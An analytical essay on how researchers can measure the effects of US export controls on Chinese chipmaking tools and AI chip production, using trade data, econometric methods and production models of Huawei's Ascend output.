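Some analysts publish the Chinese-made share of tools in China directly, but the share can differ depending on whether it is measured by spending or by number of machines. In *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) cites a Chinese research firm's figures of about 23% of spending on new tools and 35% of installed tools. If Chinese suppliers have been gaining ground, their share of installed tools should be the lower of the two. The 35% is probably a share of the number of machines, not of their value. The two figures could then both be right if a Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as a foreign one.

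### Why the data can't isolate atomic layer etching

Atomic layer etching (ALE) removes material in repeated cycles, each of which stops by itself after removing about an atom's thickness. Tariff code 8486.20 groups ALE tools with ordinary etching tools, deposition tools and lithography scanners. China's national tariff adds two more digits and has a line for plasma etching machines, but it doesn't separate ALE tools from other etching tools.

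Market data offer about the same level of detail. TechInsights has a category for "Etch & Clean", and CSET lists dry etching separately, a market worth about $18.5 billion in 2024, but gives no figure for atomic layer etching. Lam reports its sales of new etching, deposition and cleaning systems as one number. Even with more detailed data, classifying tools would be hard because some can run both ordinary and atomic layer processes.

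If atomic layer tools made up 5% of the etching equipment China imports (a figure chosen only for illustration), a ban that stopped all of them would reduce those imports by 5%. Lam's twelve-month China revenue changed by 12% when the window moved by one quarter, so a researcher would have little chance of detecting the ban in aggregate data.

A study of ALE controls therefore needs records for individual models. Toolmakers' shipping lists show the model and configuration of each machine, and licence applications describe the item. The US government can obtain both. Outside researchers would need access to these records or interviews with the engineers who run the machines.

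### Licences, tenders, satellites and teardowns

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes yearly totals of licence decisions for China, with the value of the goods. US law keeps individual applications confidential, so the totals seldom show which tool went to which fab. They also exclude exports that need no licence. An approved licence usually lasts several years, and the buyer may order less than it allows. The totals can still show whether a restriction amounts to a ban. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the Bureau licensed tools for SMIC after putting it on the Entity List in 2020.

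Chinese fabs with state funding often buy equipment through public tenders. The notices appear irregularly, but they can name the winning supplier, the type of tool and the number of machines, which makes them the best public evidence on individual fabs. However, a fab that fears sanctions has good reason to buy its most sensitive tools privately, so a fall in the number of foreign winners may reflect fewer notices rather than fewer purchases from foreign suppliers.

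Listed Chinese companies publish quarterly accounts. A chipmaker's capital spending is a useful check on its suppliers' sales, although it includes buildings as well as tools. A toolmaker's accounts can show machines that are in a fab but not yet used in production. Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools, reported a 27% fall in profit for the first half of 2025 as it absorbed the cost of new products that customers were still testing, according to Tom's Hardware.

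Commercial satellites can photograph a building site every few days. The images show when a fab gets its roof, power supply and gas plant, and sometimes a bridge to the building next door. They give an upper limit on floor space and an earliest date for production. They can't show whether the cleanroom is full of tools or which process node the fab runs.

In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip and examine its layers under an electron microscope. They can measure the distance between the centers of neighboring wires and often identify the foundry, which matters because Huawei has used dies made by TSMC. A teardown proves that somebody made at least one such chip but reveals very little about volume or yield, and the results come months after the fab processed the wafer.

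### Estimating the installed stock

Since nobody publishes the number of working tools, researchers have to build it up from shipments:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + machines installed − machines retired

Suppose a hypothetical group of fabs has 200 etching machines and installs 40, 50 and 60 more over three years. If the fabs retire 5% of the machines they have at the start of each year, they finish with 315. They finish with 350 if they retire none and 283 if they retire 10% a year. That 67-machine gap is almost half of the 150 they installed, so a study should publish the whole range of estimates.

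The starting number of installed tools is often the weakest part of the estimate, because chipmaking tools can work for decades. One remedy is to start counting when a fab opens and has no tools. The researcher must also define the unit, because an etching machine usually has several chambers that process wafers separately, and some sources count chambers instead of machines. If the data give only dollar values, the researcher must divide by an average price. For example, $200 million of imports implies 50 machines at $4 million each, or 40 at $5 million each.

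A count of installed machines should include a machine only once the fab installs it, since the buyer may store it first. Some machines will later go out of use without any record. A chip industry executive told Nikkei that Chinese companies were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. A machine stripped in this way still appears in the import data but adds nothing to capacity.

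The stock can then be turned into a rough ceiling on output:

wafers a month = machines × wafers an hour × working hours a month ÷ passes per wafer

Fifty etching machines that each handle 20 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month can make 600,000 passes. If each wafer needs 40 passes, the machines can finish at most 15,000 wafers a month. If multi-patterning raises the number of passes to 60, they can finish at most 10,000.

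### Checks for hidden capacity

Repeating this calculation for each type of tool gives the maximum output each type can support, and the lowest of these is the limit for the whole fab. A large mismatch between them is worth investigating. If a fab seems to have enough etching machines for 15,000 wafers a month but only enough scanners for 8,000, the researcher may have missed some scanners, or the fab may have bought etching tools early because it expected new export controls.

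Another check is to compare the importing country's records with the exporting country's. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The same comparison works for heading 8486. Smaller differences are normal, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't. Goods that pass through a third country can also appear under different origins in the two sets of records.

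Researchers should count an old-node fab and an advanced fab together if a bridge carries wafers between them, even if the company reports them separately. Satellite images can reveal the bridge, and tenders may show whether the older fab bought more etching and deposition tools than its declared output requires. A teardown showing that an advanced chip was made before the advanced fab supposedly opened would also suggest that the older fab was helping to make advanced chips.

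These checks work best when the sources are independent. Two news articles that both rely on TechInsights, or on the same customs table, count as one piece of evidence.

| Link in the chain | Best source | How often | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Official texts, with company disclosures | As issued | Letters to individual companies may stay secret |
| Licence decisions | Bureau of Industry and Security totals | Yearly | Approval doesn't mean shipment, and the tool is rarely identified |
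| Shipments | Customs data from both ends, checked against toolmakers' revenue | Monthly and quarterly | Broad codes, and factories outside the toolmaker's home country |
| Installed tools | Stock estimate, with tenders for individual fabs | Yearly | Unknown starting stock, retirements and stored machines |
| Wafer capacity | Lowest ceiling across tool types, checked against filings and satellite images | Quarterly to yearly | Uncertain number of passes per wafer, and shared tools |
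| Working chips | Capacity multiplied by an estimated yield, with teardowns to confirm the node and foundry | Irregular | Yield is secret, and a teardown doesn't show volume |
| AI computing power | Estimates of chips in use, by location and user | Irregular | Smuggled, idle and rented chips |
| Military or economic capability | Case studies of particular systems or industries | Irregular | Secrecy, and many other causes of change |

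## Estimating the effect of a control against a comparison group

Trade and company data show what happened after a rule, but not what would have happened without it. Researchers can estimate this counterfactual from a comparison group, such as tools the rule didn't cover, countries it didn't restrict or companies it didn't name. Four recent studies use comparison groups to estimate the effects of US restrictions on China, but only one examines trade in chipmaking tools.

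### Difference-in-differences and the stockpiling problem

The basic method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Difference-in-differences suits a rule that took effect on a clear date and did not apply to a similar group. The two groups can start at different levels. The method's main assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups (or by the same percentage, if the researcher uses logarithms).

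The choice of the "before" period matters a great deal when buyers expect a rule. In this hypothetical example, Chinese fabs stock up on controlled tools in the year before the rule takes effect.

| Imports | Base year | Year before the rule takes effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tools | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Uncontrolled tools | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Difference | 0 | +50 | −40 |

The effect is (80 − 160) − (120 − 110) = −90 when measured from the stockpiling year, and (80 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −40 when measured from the base year. China imported 240 controlled tools over the last two years combined, 10 more than the 230 expected from the comparison group.

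The figure of −90 is misleading because it treats a buying rush as normal demand. The figure of −40 correctly describes the shortfall in the final year, but it doesn't show that the rule denied China 40 tools, because fabs bought 50 extra tools early and may have needed fewer afterwards. The data don't yet show whether the ban worked or only changed the timing of purchases.

A third year of data would help distinguish lost imports from early purchases. If controlled imports stay at 80 while uncontrolled imports rise to 130, the three-year total for controlled imports is 320, against a predicted 360. Early purchases can't explain that shortfall of 40 tools. If controlled imports recover to 130 instead, the rule mainly affected when China bought the tools.

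A study should therefore start before buyers could expect the rule and continue until the fabs would have used up their early purchases. It should report both the yearly and the cumulative effect. The cumulative effect matters especially for chipmaking tools because a machine bought early can make chips for decades.

### Event studies and rules with many dates

An event study estimates a separate effect for each period, measured from one reference period:

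effect in period k = (treated − comparison in period k) − (treated − comparison in the reference period)

The bottom row of the table is a small event study with the base year as the reference. Event studies suit questions about timing, such as how soon an effect appears and whether it fades. They also require parallel trends, but they provide a partial check, because estimates from before the rule should be close to zero. The +50 in the example means the gap between the groups was already changing before the rule. Small estimates before the rule are reassuring, though they can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards.

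Export controls often take effect on different dates for different products and companies. A conventional regression then compares some newly controlled products or companies with ones that were already controlled. Suppose the United States listed a company in 2019 and it is still shrinking as a result in 2022. If the regression compares a company listed in 2022 with that one, it underestimates the harm. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each controlled product or company only with those not under controls at the time.

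### Triple differences, synthetic controls and gravity models

Chinese demand for all chipmaking tools might change in the same month as a rule, and so might world demand for the controlled tools. A triple difference removes both kinds of change:

effect = (change in controlled exports − change in uncontrolled exports, to China) − (the same gap, to other countries)

Suppose controlled exports to China fall by 30% while uncontrolled ones fall by 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the gap in other countries is 15 points because the controlled tools are selling badly everywhere, subtracting that gap leaves a triple difference of 5 points. The method suits a rule that covers only some products and destinations. It assumes that, without the rule, the gap between the two types of product would have changed by the same amount in China and elsewhere. A surge in Chinese demand for only the controlled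 tools would violate this assumption.

A synthetic control suits a single treated unit, such as one large foundry. The researcher builds a weighted average of untreated units that closely follows the treated one before the rule:

effect in year t = treated unit in year t − (w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …)

A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated units, chosen to match the treated unit before the rule took effect. The weights are usually zero or more and add up to one. The method assumes that this average would have continued to match the treated unit without the rule, and that the rule didn't affect the other units. To judge uncertainty, the researcher can repeat the analysis for each untreated unit as if the rule had applied to it. If the rule had a real effect, the estimate for the treated unit should be unusually large compared with the others. China as a whole is a poor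 candidate for this method because no mixture of other countries closely resembles its chip industry.

Gravity models suit questions about trade diversion, such as whether Japan sells more when the United States sells less. In the simplest form, trade grows with the size of the two economies and shrinks with the barriers between them:

exports from A to B = constant × (size of A × size of B) ÷ barriers between A and B

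Modern versions replace most of these quantities with fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each exporter, destination, product and month, or for combinations of them. The assumption is that these adjustments capture everything else that affects the trade.

### What happened to trade in tools

Bonnet and colleagues combine a gravity model with a triple difference, so their study tests the shipments link in the chain from a rule to its results. They estimated the model once for American exports and once for those of six other economies: the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Their equation is, in essence,

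exports = exp(β × After × China × Controlled + fixed effects)

The three named variables each equal one or zero, so β applies only to controlled products going to China after a rule. The corresponding percentage change is 100 × (e^β − 1). The model also keeps months with no trade, which a regression on logarithms would discard.

The table gives the results as percentages. The 95% ranges follow from the published standard errors.

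| Exports to China | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| American equipment | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| American chips | −22% | −39% to 0% |
| Other economies' equipment | +66% | +38% to +100% |
| Other economies' chips | 0% | −12% to +14% |

The estimates show no clear fall in American equipment exports, although the broad product codes could hide a fall in the restricted machines. Relative to the comparison group, equipment exports to China clearly rose from the EU (by 139%), Singapore (94%) and Japan (65%). Taiwan's fell by 38%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

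Not all of this is business that American companies lost, because some of Singapore's increase may come from their own factories there.

The increase also includes stockpiling. In the event study, equipment exports from the six economies track the comparison group closely before the US rules, then rise sharply relative to it about eight months after them. By then, Chinese buyers expected Dutch and Japanese rules as well. The close match before the US rules can't rule out this rush, because the rush happened afterward. The data end in August 2024, too early to show whether high purchases in 2023 and early 2024 reduced later ones.

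Chinese demand also complicates the estimate. Ideally, the model would adjust for China's demand for each product in each month, but the rule also varies by product and month, so the adjustment would absorb its effect. Bonnet and colleagues instead adjusted for demand across broader groups of products, and the estimate for equipment dropped from 66% to 37%. It remained statistically significant, but the drop suggests that a good part of the original figure could reflect rising Chinese demand.

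The published range is probably also too narrow. Five controlled equipment codes and six exporters make only 30 treated trade flows, all to China. The standard errors allow for correlation between months within each flow but treat the flows as independent, even though a Chinese decision to build more fabs would affect many of them at once.

China's total equipment imports rose sharply from late 2023, so the early US controls had not cut the country's overall access to foreign tools by then. They may have changed which tools it could buy, but total imports don't measure that.

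### What happened to American suppliers

The shipments link also includes whether suppliers stopped selling to particular customers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Securing Technological Leadership?* using a commercial database of ties between companies. They found 92 Chinese organisations on US control lists with ties to 358 American suppliers. Of those suppliers, 176 had a tie at about the time of the listing.

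The study compared affected suppliers with other American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. For each round of listings, it covered the three years before and after, and it excluded companies from the comparison once a listing had affected them.

Affected suppliers ended more relationships than the rules required. They cut ties with 50–75% more Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared a customer might resell their products to a listed company. The suppliers did not find enough replacement customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years.

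These are changes in recorded ties, not in shipments. The database relies on public sources such as company filings and press releases. A company may keep selling to a customer under a licence but stop mentioning that customer publicly, and the database could then wrongly show the tie as broken.

Crosignani and colleagues also used a different kind of event study, common in finance. It compares each share's return with the return that general market movements would predict:

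abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

The method is suited to estimating what investors think a rule will cost. It assumes that the news was a surprise and that nothing else affected the same shares at the time. In the study, suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5%, measured by adding up abnormal returns from ten days before each announcement to twenty days after. There was no sign of abnormal movement beforehand. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

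The sample has 250 events involving 156 suppliers. Many events share a date because one listing can affect several suppliers, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 250 unrelated events would. The share-price loss is also a forecast by investors, who may have been reacting partly to the prospect of further controls.

Company accounts also show lower revenue, profitability and employment at affected suppliers. For most of this analysis, the researchers kept a supplier only if its customer's first listing had also produced the largest fall in the supplier's share price. This excluded 17 of the 156 suppliers and could exaggerate the harm by favouring those where it was visible. The results were similar but less precise when the researchers included all 156.

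Suppliers' losses are a cost of the policy and can't show whether it achieved its aim. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the study's co-authors, accepts that controls reduce sales but argues that the relevant measure is American companies' position relative to competitors. The study also has some evidence on relative position. Listed Chinese companies formed new ties with Chinese suppliers, and revenue rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, which is consistent with the trade data.

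### What happened to listed Chinese companies

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that Chinese companies on the Entity List suffered large losses despite those substitutes. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They used annual accounts from 2012 to 2024.

Of 1,227 listed Chinese organisations, 660 matched records in a financial database, and 149 of those had enough data to study. The comparison group came from about 115,000 unlisted companies in the same 57 industries. Listed companies were much larger, averaging about 700 million yuan in revenue before listing, compared with 142 million for unlisted companies. The analysis therefore gave more weight to unlisted companies that were similar to the listed ones.

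Their main method estimates an effect for each group of companies listed in the same year, then averages across the groups:

effect on group g in year t = average change in group g − weighted average change in companies still unlisted in year t

The changes for listed and unlisted companies are both measured from the year before listing. The weights make the unlisted companies resemble the listed ones, so the estimate only has to assume parallel trends between companies with similar characteristics.

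| Outcome over five years after listing | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Current liabilities | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, solvency ratio and current ratio | No statistically significant effect |

The seven declines are statistically significant. The revenue loss was about 35% after one year and 82% after five. The five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, so it can't be used to forecast losses for companies listed later, under different rules.

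As a check, the researchers repeatedly drew one comparison company at random for each listed company, with a higher chance of choosing companies with similar revenue, assets and profit. Averaged over many draws, this works like a synthetic control, except that the weights don't depend on how closely companies' past growth matches. The results broadly agreed with the main ones. The published bands show how much the results vary with the choice of comparison companies, and they aren't ordinary confidence intervals. Revenue fell in every industry group, and fastest in electronics and computers.

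The sample excludes companies with fewer than three years of accounts after listing. It therefore omits companies that closed soon after being listed, which may partly explain the apparent lack of effect on solvency. It also omits companies listed in 2023 and 2024, when the United States added 491 Chinese organisations to the list.

Other features could exaggerate the losses. If a listed company moves business to an unlisted affiliate, its own revenue falls sharply while the wider group keeps operating. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe this systematically. They also suggest that customers may avoid listed companies and buy from other suppliers. If those suppliers are in the comparison group, their gains add to the measured loss.

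Listing seems to harm the named companies. The study estimates the rule's effect on economic capability, the last link in the chain, without measuring the links in between, such as how many tools a listed chipmaker lost or how many fewer chips it made. It also doesn't test list-based controls on tools.

### A patent study and a circular comparison

*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses patent applications to study how technical knowledge moves between China and the United States. It counts monthly applications from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 technical fields. The event it studies came in January 2018, when the United States imposed tariffs on washing machines and solar panels. The study therefore doesn't test any step in the causal chain for chipmaking tools, and is useful here mainly for its design.

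Across all fields, American applications in China fell by only about 5%, and Chinese applications in the United States hardly changed. The researchers then used a machine-learning method to sort the fields into three groups by how applications changed after January 2018. They labelled the group with the largest falls as the one affected by US policy. For American applications in China, that group contained 4,633 fields, or 11.8% of the total.

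The next estimate is a triple difference, which compares these fields with others and American applicants with those from elsewhere. In the version that handles zeros best, the estimated fall is about 35% for American applications in China and about 21% for Chinese applications in the United States. The coefficients are −0.424 and −0.230, with standard errors of only 0.013 and 0.018.

The researchers chose the treated fields because applications had fallen in them, which biases the estimate however small its standard errors are. Random variation alone would produce falls in some fields and rises in others, and the sorting also found a group with a rise of 0.498 on the logarithmic scale, compared with a fall of 0.662 in the treated group.

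The trends add to the doubt. The falling group has an estimated upward trend of 0.0144 a month, which adds about 0.52 between the three years before the event and the three years after. That offsets most of the −0.66. In the rising group, a downward trend offsets most of the rise. The measured effect in both groups is therefore largely a departure from a fitted trend line, and the number of patents changed much less.

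Yang and colleagues ran a placebo test, which applies the method where there should be no effect. They picked 1,000 random sets of fields, and none gave a result like the original. But the random sets had not gone through the sorting, so their results were bound to differ. A fair test would repeat the procedure, including the sorting, with a false event date in 2016. Another would sort the fields using half the months and estimate the effect in the other half.

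A study of chip controls could mistakenly count a fab as treated only if its output fell. The text of the rule should determine which fabs count as treated.

### Advancing targets

None of the four studies measures installed tools, wafer capacity or working chips, which matter most in judging a control on tools. Applying these methods to fabs will make the problems above worse, because there are far fewer fabs than companies or trade flows.

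The United States tends to restrict companies and technologies because they are advancing, which can bias a comparison with unrestricted ones. Suppose that without the rule, a listed fab would have grown by 30% and an unlisted fab by 10%. If the rule holds the listed fab to 10%, a simple comparison shows no effect, although the true effect is −20 percentage points. The comparison can also overstate the effect if officials act after an exceptionally good year, because output may have fallen back anyway.

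Researchers should compare each targeted company with companies that were growing equally fast before the rule, or with companies the United States listed later for similar reasons. Matching on size alone isn't enough. An event study covering several years before the rule can test whether the two groups were following similar trends. Researchers should also calculate how far those trends would have to diverge after the rule, for unrelated reasons, to eliminate the estimated effect. If a divergence no larger than those seen before the rule would eliminate it, the finding is weak.

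### Subsidies at the same time

China's main state chip fund had about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019. New subsidies can increase tool imports while a control reduces them, and the two effects may cancel out.

One remedy is to compare fabs with similar state support but different exposure to the rule. Another is to compare controlled and uncontrolled tools within the same construction project. The analysis should adjust only for support that the government had already committed before the rule. If Beijing increases support because of a control, the extra money is part of the control's effect, and adjusting for it would leave that part out of the estimate.

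To test whether subsidies are distorting the estimate, the researcher can look at imports of tools that are subsidized but not controlled, and that can't replace the controlled ones. If imports of these tools and of controlled tools show a similar jump at the same time, subsidies probably explain at least part of the jump in controlled tools.

### Demand that moves to the comparison group

A fab that can't buy a controlled machine may buy an uncontrolled one instead. If an export control leads a fab to replace ten purchases this way, difference-in-differences subtracts the change in uncontrolled imports (+10) from the change in controlled imports (−10) and gives −20, even though the total number of machines imported hasn't changed.

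A better comparison group contains products that the fab can't use as substitutes, such as machines for making display panels. The study should also report total purchases, which show how much of the loss buyers replaced. It can test for switching by repeating the estimate with close substitutes as the comparison group, then with distant ones. If the effect is much larger with close substitutes, buyers have probably switched to them.

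Rerouting through other countries creates a similar problem. Bonnet and colleagues found that equipment exports from the six economies to Southeast Asia also rose, by about half as much as those to China. If some of those machines continued to China, their main comparison group includes hidden Chinese purchases and the true increase is larger. But the machines may also have gone to new fabs in the region. The researchers found no comparable rise in American exports to Southeast Asia.

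### Allied rules on other dates

The study by Bonnet and colleagues attributes a 28% rise in equipment exports to the American rule of October 2022 and a 74% rise to the American rule of October 2023. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own rules between those dates, but the model has no separate terms for them. The 74% figure therefore combines the response to the American rule with purchases made before and after the allied rules.

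To separate the effects of different countries' rules, researchers can record each rule by exporting country, product and date, along with the date when buyers first had good reason to expect it. A study of the American rule alone could end before buyers expected the other rules, but that would leave a very short period in which to measure its effect. A Dutch rule should reduce Dutch exports of the tools it covers after it takes effect, without a matching fall in Japanese exports of tools that remain unrestricted. If exports from every country change together, the cause is more likely to be Chinese demand or a shared expectation of new rules, and researchers can estimate only the combined effect.

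## Estimating how many chips the controls have prevented

Comparison groups are of little use for estimating how the controls have affected China's AI chip output, because one foundry, SMIC, has made nearly all of the country's domestic AI chips, and no similar foundry escaped the controls. Researchers instead model production by multiplying figures for each stage of manufacturing to estimate how many chips China can make, then repeating the calculation without the controls.

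### A production model, step by step

The model starts with the number of working dies:

good dies a year = wafers a month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, after allowing for waste at the round edge.

Packaging then mounts the dies on a shared base and connects them to their memory. Some processors fail at this stage:

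logic limit = good dies a year ÷ dies per processor × packaging yield

Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the dies to supply them with data quickly. The 910C uses eight stacks.

memory limit = HBM stacks a year ÷ stacks per processor × packaging yield

Output is the lower of the two limits, or lower still if the packaging plants run out of capacity.

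Suppose SMIC devotes 5,000 wafers a month to the 910C, with a die yield of 40% and a packaging yield of 75%. Its 60,000 wafers a year hold 4.8 million dies, of which 1.92 million work. At two dies per processor, that is enough for 960,000 processors, of which 720,000 are still working after packaging. If the die yield were 80%, SMIC would need only 2,500 wafers a month for the same output.

If Huawei can get only 4 million HBM stacks a year, memory limits its output to 375,000 processors, and almost half of the good dies have no memory to go with them. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

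| Change | Processors a year with ample HBM | Processors a year with 4 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 | 375,000 |
| 10,000 wafers a month | 1,440,000 | 375,000 |
| Die yield of 80% | 1,440,000 | 375,000 |
| Die yield of 20% | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Dies of 400 mm², same yield | 1,287,000 | 375,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 864,000 | 450,000 |
| Twice as many HBM stacks | 720,000 | 720,000 |

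When the supply of memory limits chip production, doubling the number of wafers or the die yield does not increase output. A researcher therefore needs to know what limits production before spending months on a better estimate of SMIC's yield.

### What SMIC's yields might be

The 40% yield reported by Hindustan Times is the highest of three published estimates. Morgan Stanley expected a 30% yield for Huawei's AI dies by the end of 2025, on 7,000 wafers a month, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. That article relied on a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

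These estimates may not conflict, because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered evenly,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those dies work, the same process would yield 12% for 800 mm² dies. The same formula gives about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for 400 mm² dies. Because the 70% is an assumption, the rough match with the reported yields only weakly supports them.

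The formula suggests why Huawei chose two 400 mm² dies for its 2026 processor, the Ascend 950. A wafer would produce about 50 good dies instead of 14, with roughly twice the total working area.

Estimates of packaging yield are closer together. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told CSIS about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC takes about three months for similar nodes. Most wafers that SMIC starts after April therefore count towards the next year's output.

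### The stock of DUV scanners

Chinese fabs bought scanners heavily before and after the Dutch licence requirement of September 2023. Shen reports in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that imports reached $2.58 billion in the first seven months of 2023, already more than the $2.36 billion ASML had projected. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24% in the second quarter to 46% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*.

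The surge continued in 2024, when China bought 90 immersion scanners, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire's congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). His source is the House Select Committee's investigation of toolmakers. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reaches the same number in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by multiplying the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide by China's reported 70% share.

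The total stock of DUV machines in China is less certain. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023, but doesn't say who made the estimate. The figure probably covers only immersion scanners. ASML's head in China told TMTPost (2023) that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and measurement machines there by the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware later acknowledged that an article putting the DUV total at 600 by 2025 was based on a mistranslation.

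AEI estimates that the 90 scanners bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. This is probably too high, because it assumes that each scanner handles 275 wafers an hour for every hour of the year, or 2.4 million passes per scanner. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and multi-patterning repeats about a dozen of them two to four times. If each wafer needs 120 passes and each scanner runs at half its rated speed for 600 hours a month, the 90 scanners could process about 740,000 wafers a year.

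But AEI's conclusion that China has enough scanners for Huawei's plans still holds after the correction. At 80 dies per wafer and a 40% yield, those wafers would produce about 24 million good dies, compared with Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million.

### Rival estimates of AI chip output

IAPS claims that China will make 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026, but gives no source or method. AEI gives the same range and cites an article in Time by Jared Cohen, so the two organisations may be repeating one estimate. The range looks too low as a count of chips, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million processors in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million.

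The claim is more plausible if it refers to a share of computing power. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei's share is a little under 4%, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its share would be about 0.5% in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Including Google and other US chip designers would lower all these percentages.

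*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a similar model and estimates 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) assumes quantities instead of modelling the supply of parts. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises Huawei's own plans, as reported by Bloomberg.

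| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | None | Testimony, with no published method |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | High end of the estimates he found |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the median case |
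| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (910C with Chinese HBM) | Supply of dies and memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Supply of each type of memory |

McGuire says his high case for 2025 is double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published a matching figure three months earlier. He gives SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000–300,000 finished chips, which is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. The estimates from Patel and colleagues and from Epoch AI match, but they aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for HBM production.

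Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for about 240,000 processors in 2026, slightly fewer than Patel and colleagues forecast. Epoch AI's total is higher mostly because it includes 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts, when memory speed matters less.

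The redesign limits what researchers can learn from counting chips. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and the 950 series has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

### China with EUV

AI Frontiers' scenario, in which SMIC becomes the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, doesn't specify how many chips SMIC would make. The production model can be used to estimate the number by assuming that EUV raises SMIC's yield from 40% to 80% and doubles the number of transistors on each die. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per mm² for SMIC's best process and 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. The estimate also assumes that twice the transistors give twice the computing power and that SMIC still uses 5,000 wafers a month. The table measures output in processors of today's quality.

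| | 4 million HBM stacks | Ample HBM |
|---|---|---|
| DUV scanners only | 375,000 | 720,000 |
| EUV scanners | 750,000 | 2,880,000 |

The total shortfall is about 2.5 million processors. Adding EUV alone would recover 375,000 of them, or 15%. If Huawei already had ample HBM, adding EUV would recover 2.16 million, or 86%. The figures differ because each constraint limits the benefit of removing the other. A study should report the effect of EUV under both conditions, since a single percentage would depend on an arbitrary choice of which constraint to remove first.

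This example also attributes the entire improvement in yield to EUV, although better etching, deposition and inspection tools would probably contribute. McGuire names both EUV scanners and advanced American etching and deposition equipment as tools that SMIC may need for 5 nm, but doesn't divide the shortfall between them. In a hypothetical split where EUV raised the yield only to 60% and other tools provided the remaining improvement, EUV would recover 1.44 million processors and the other tools 720,000, assuming ample HBM. Measuring the actual split would require yield data from a fab that gained or lost one type of tool while keeping the others.

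Patel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to memory. They estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000, using SMIC's existing DUV process. The 5 million is an upper limit because they assume that all of SMIC's most advanced capacity goes to Ascends and none to phone chips or Cambricon.

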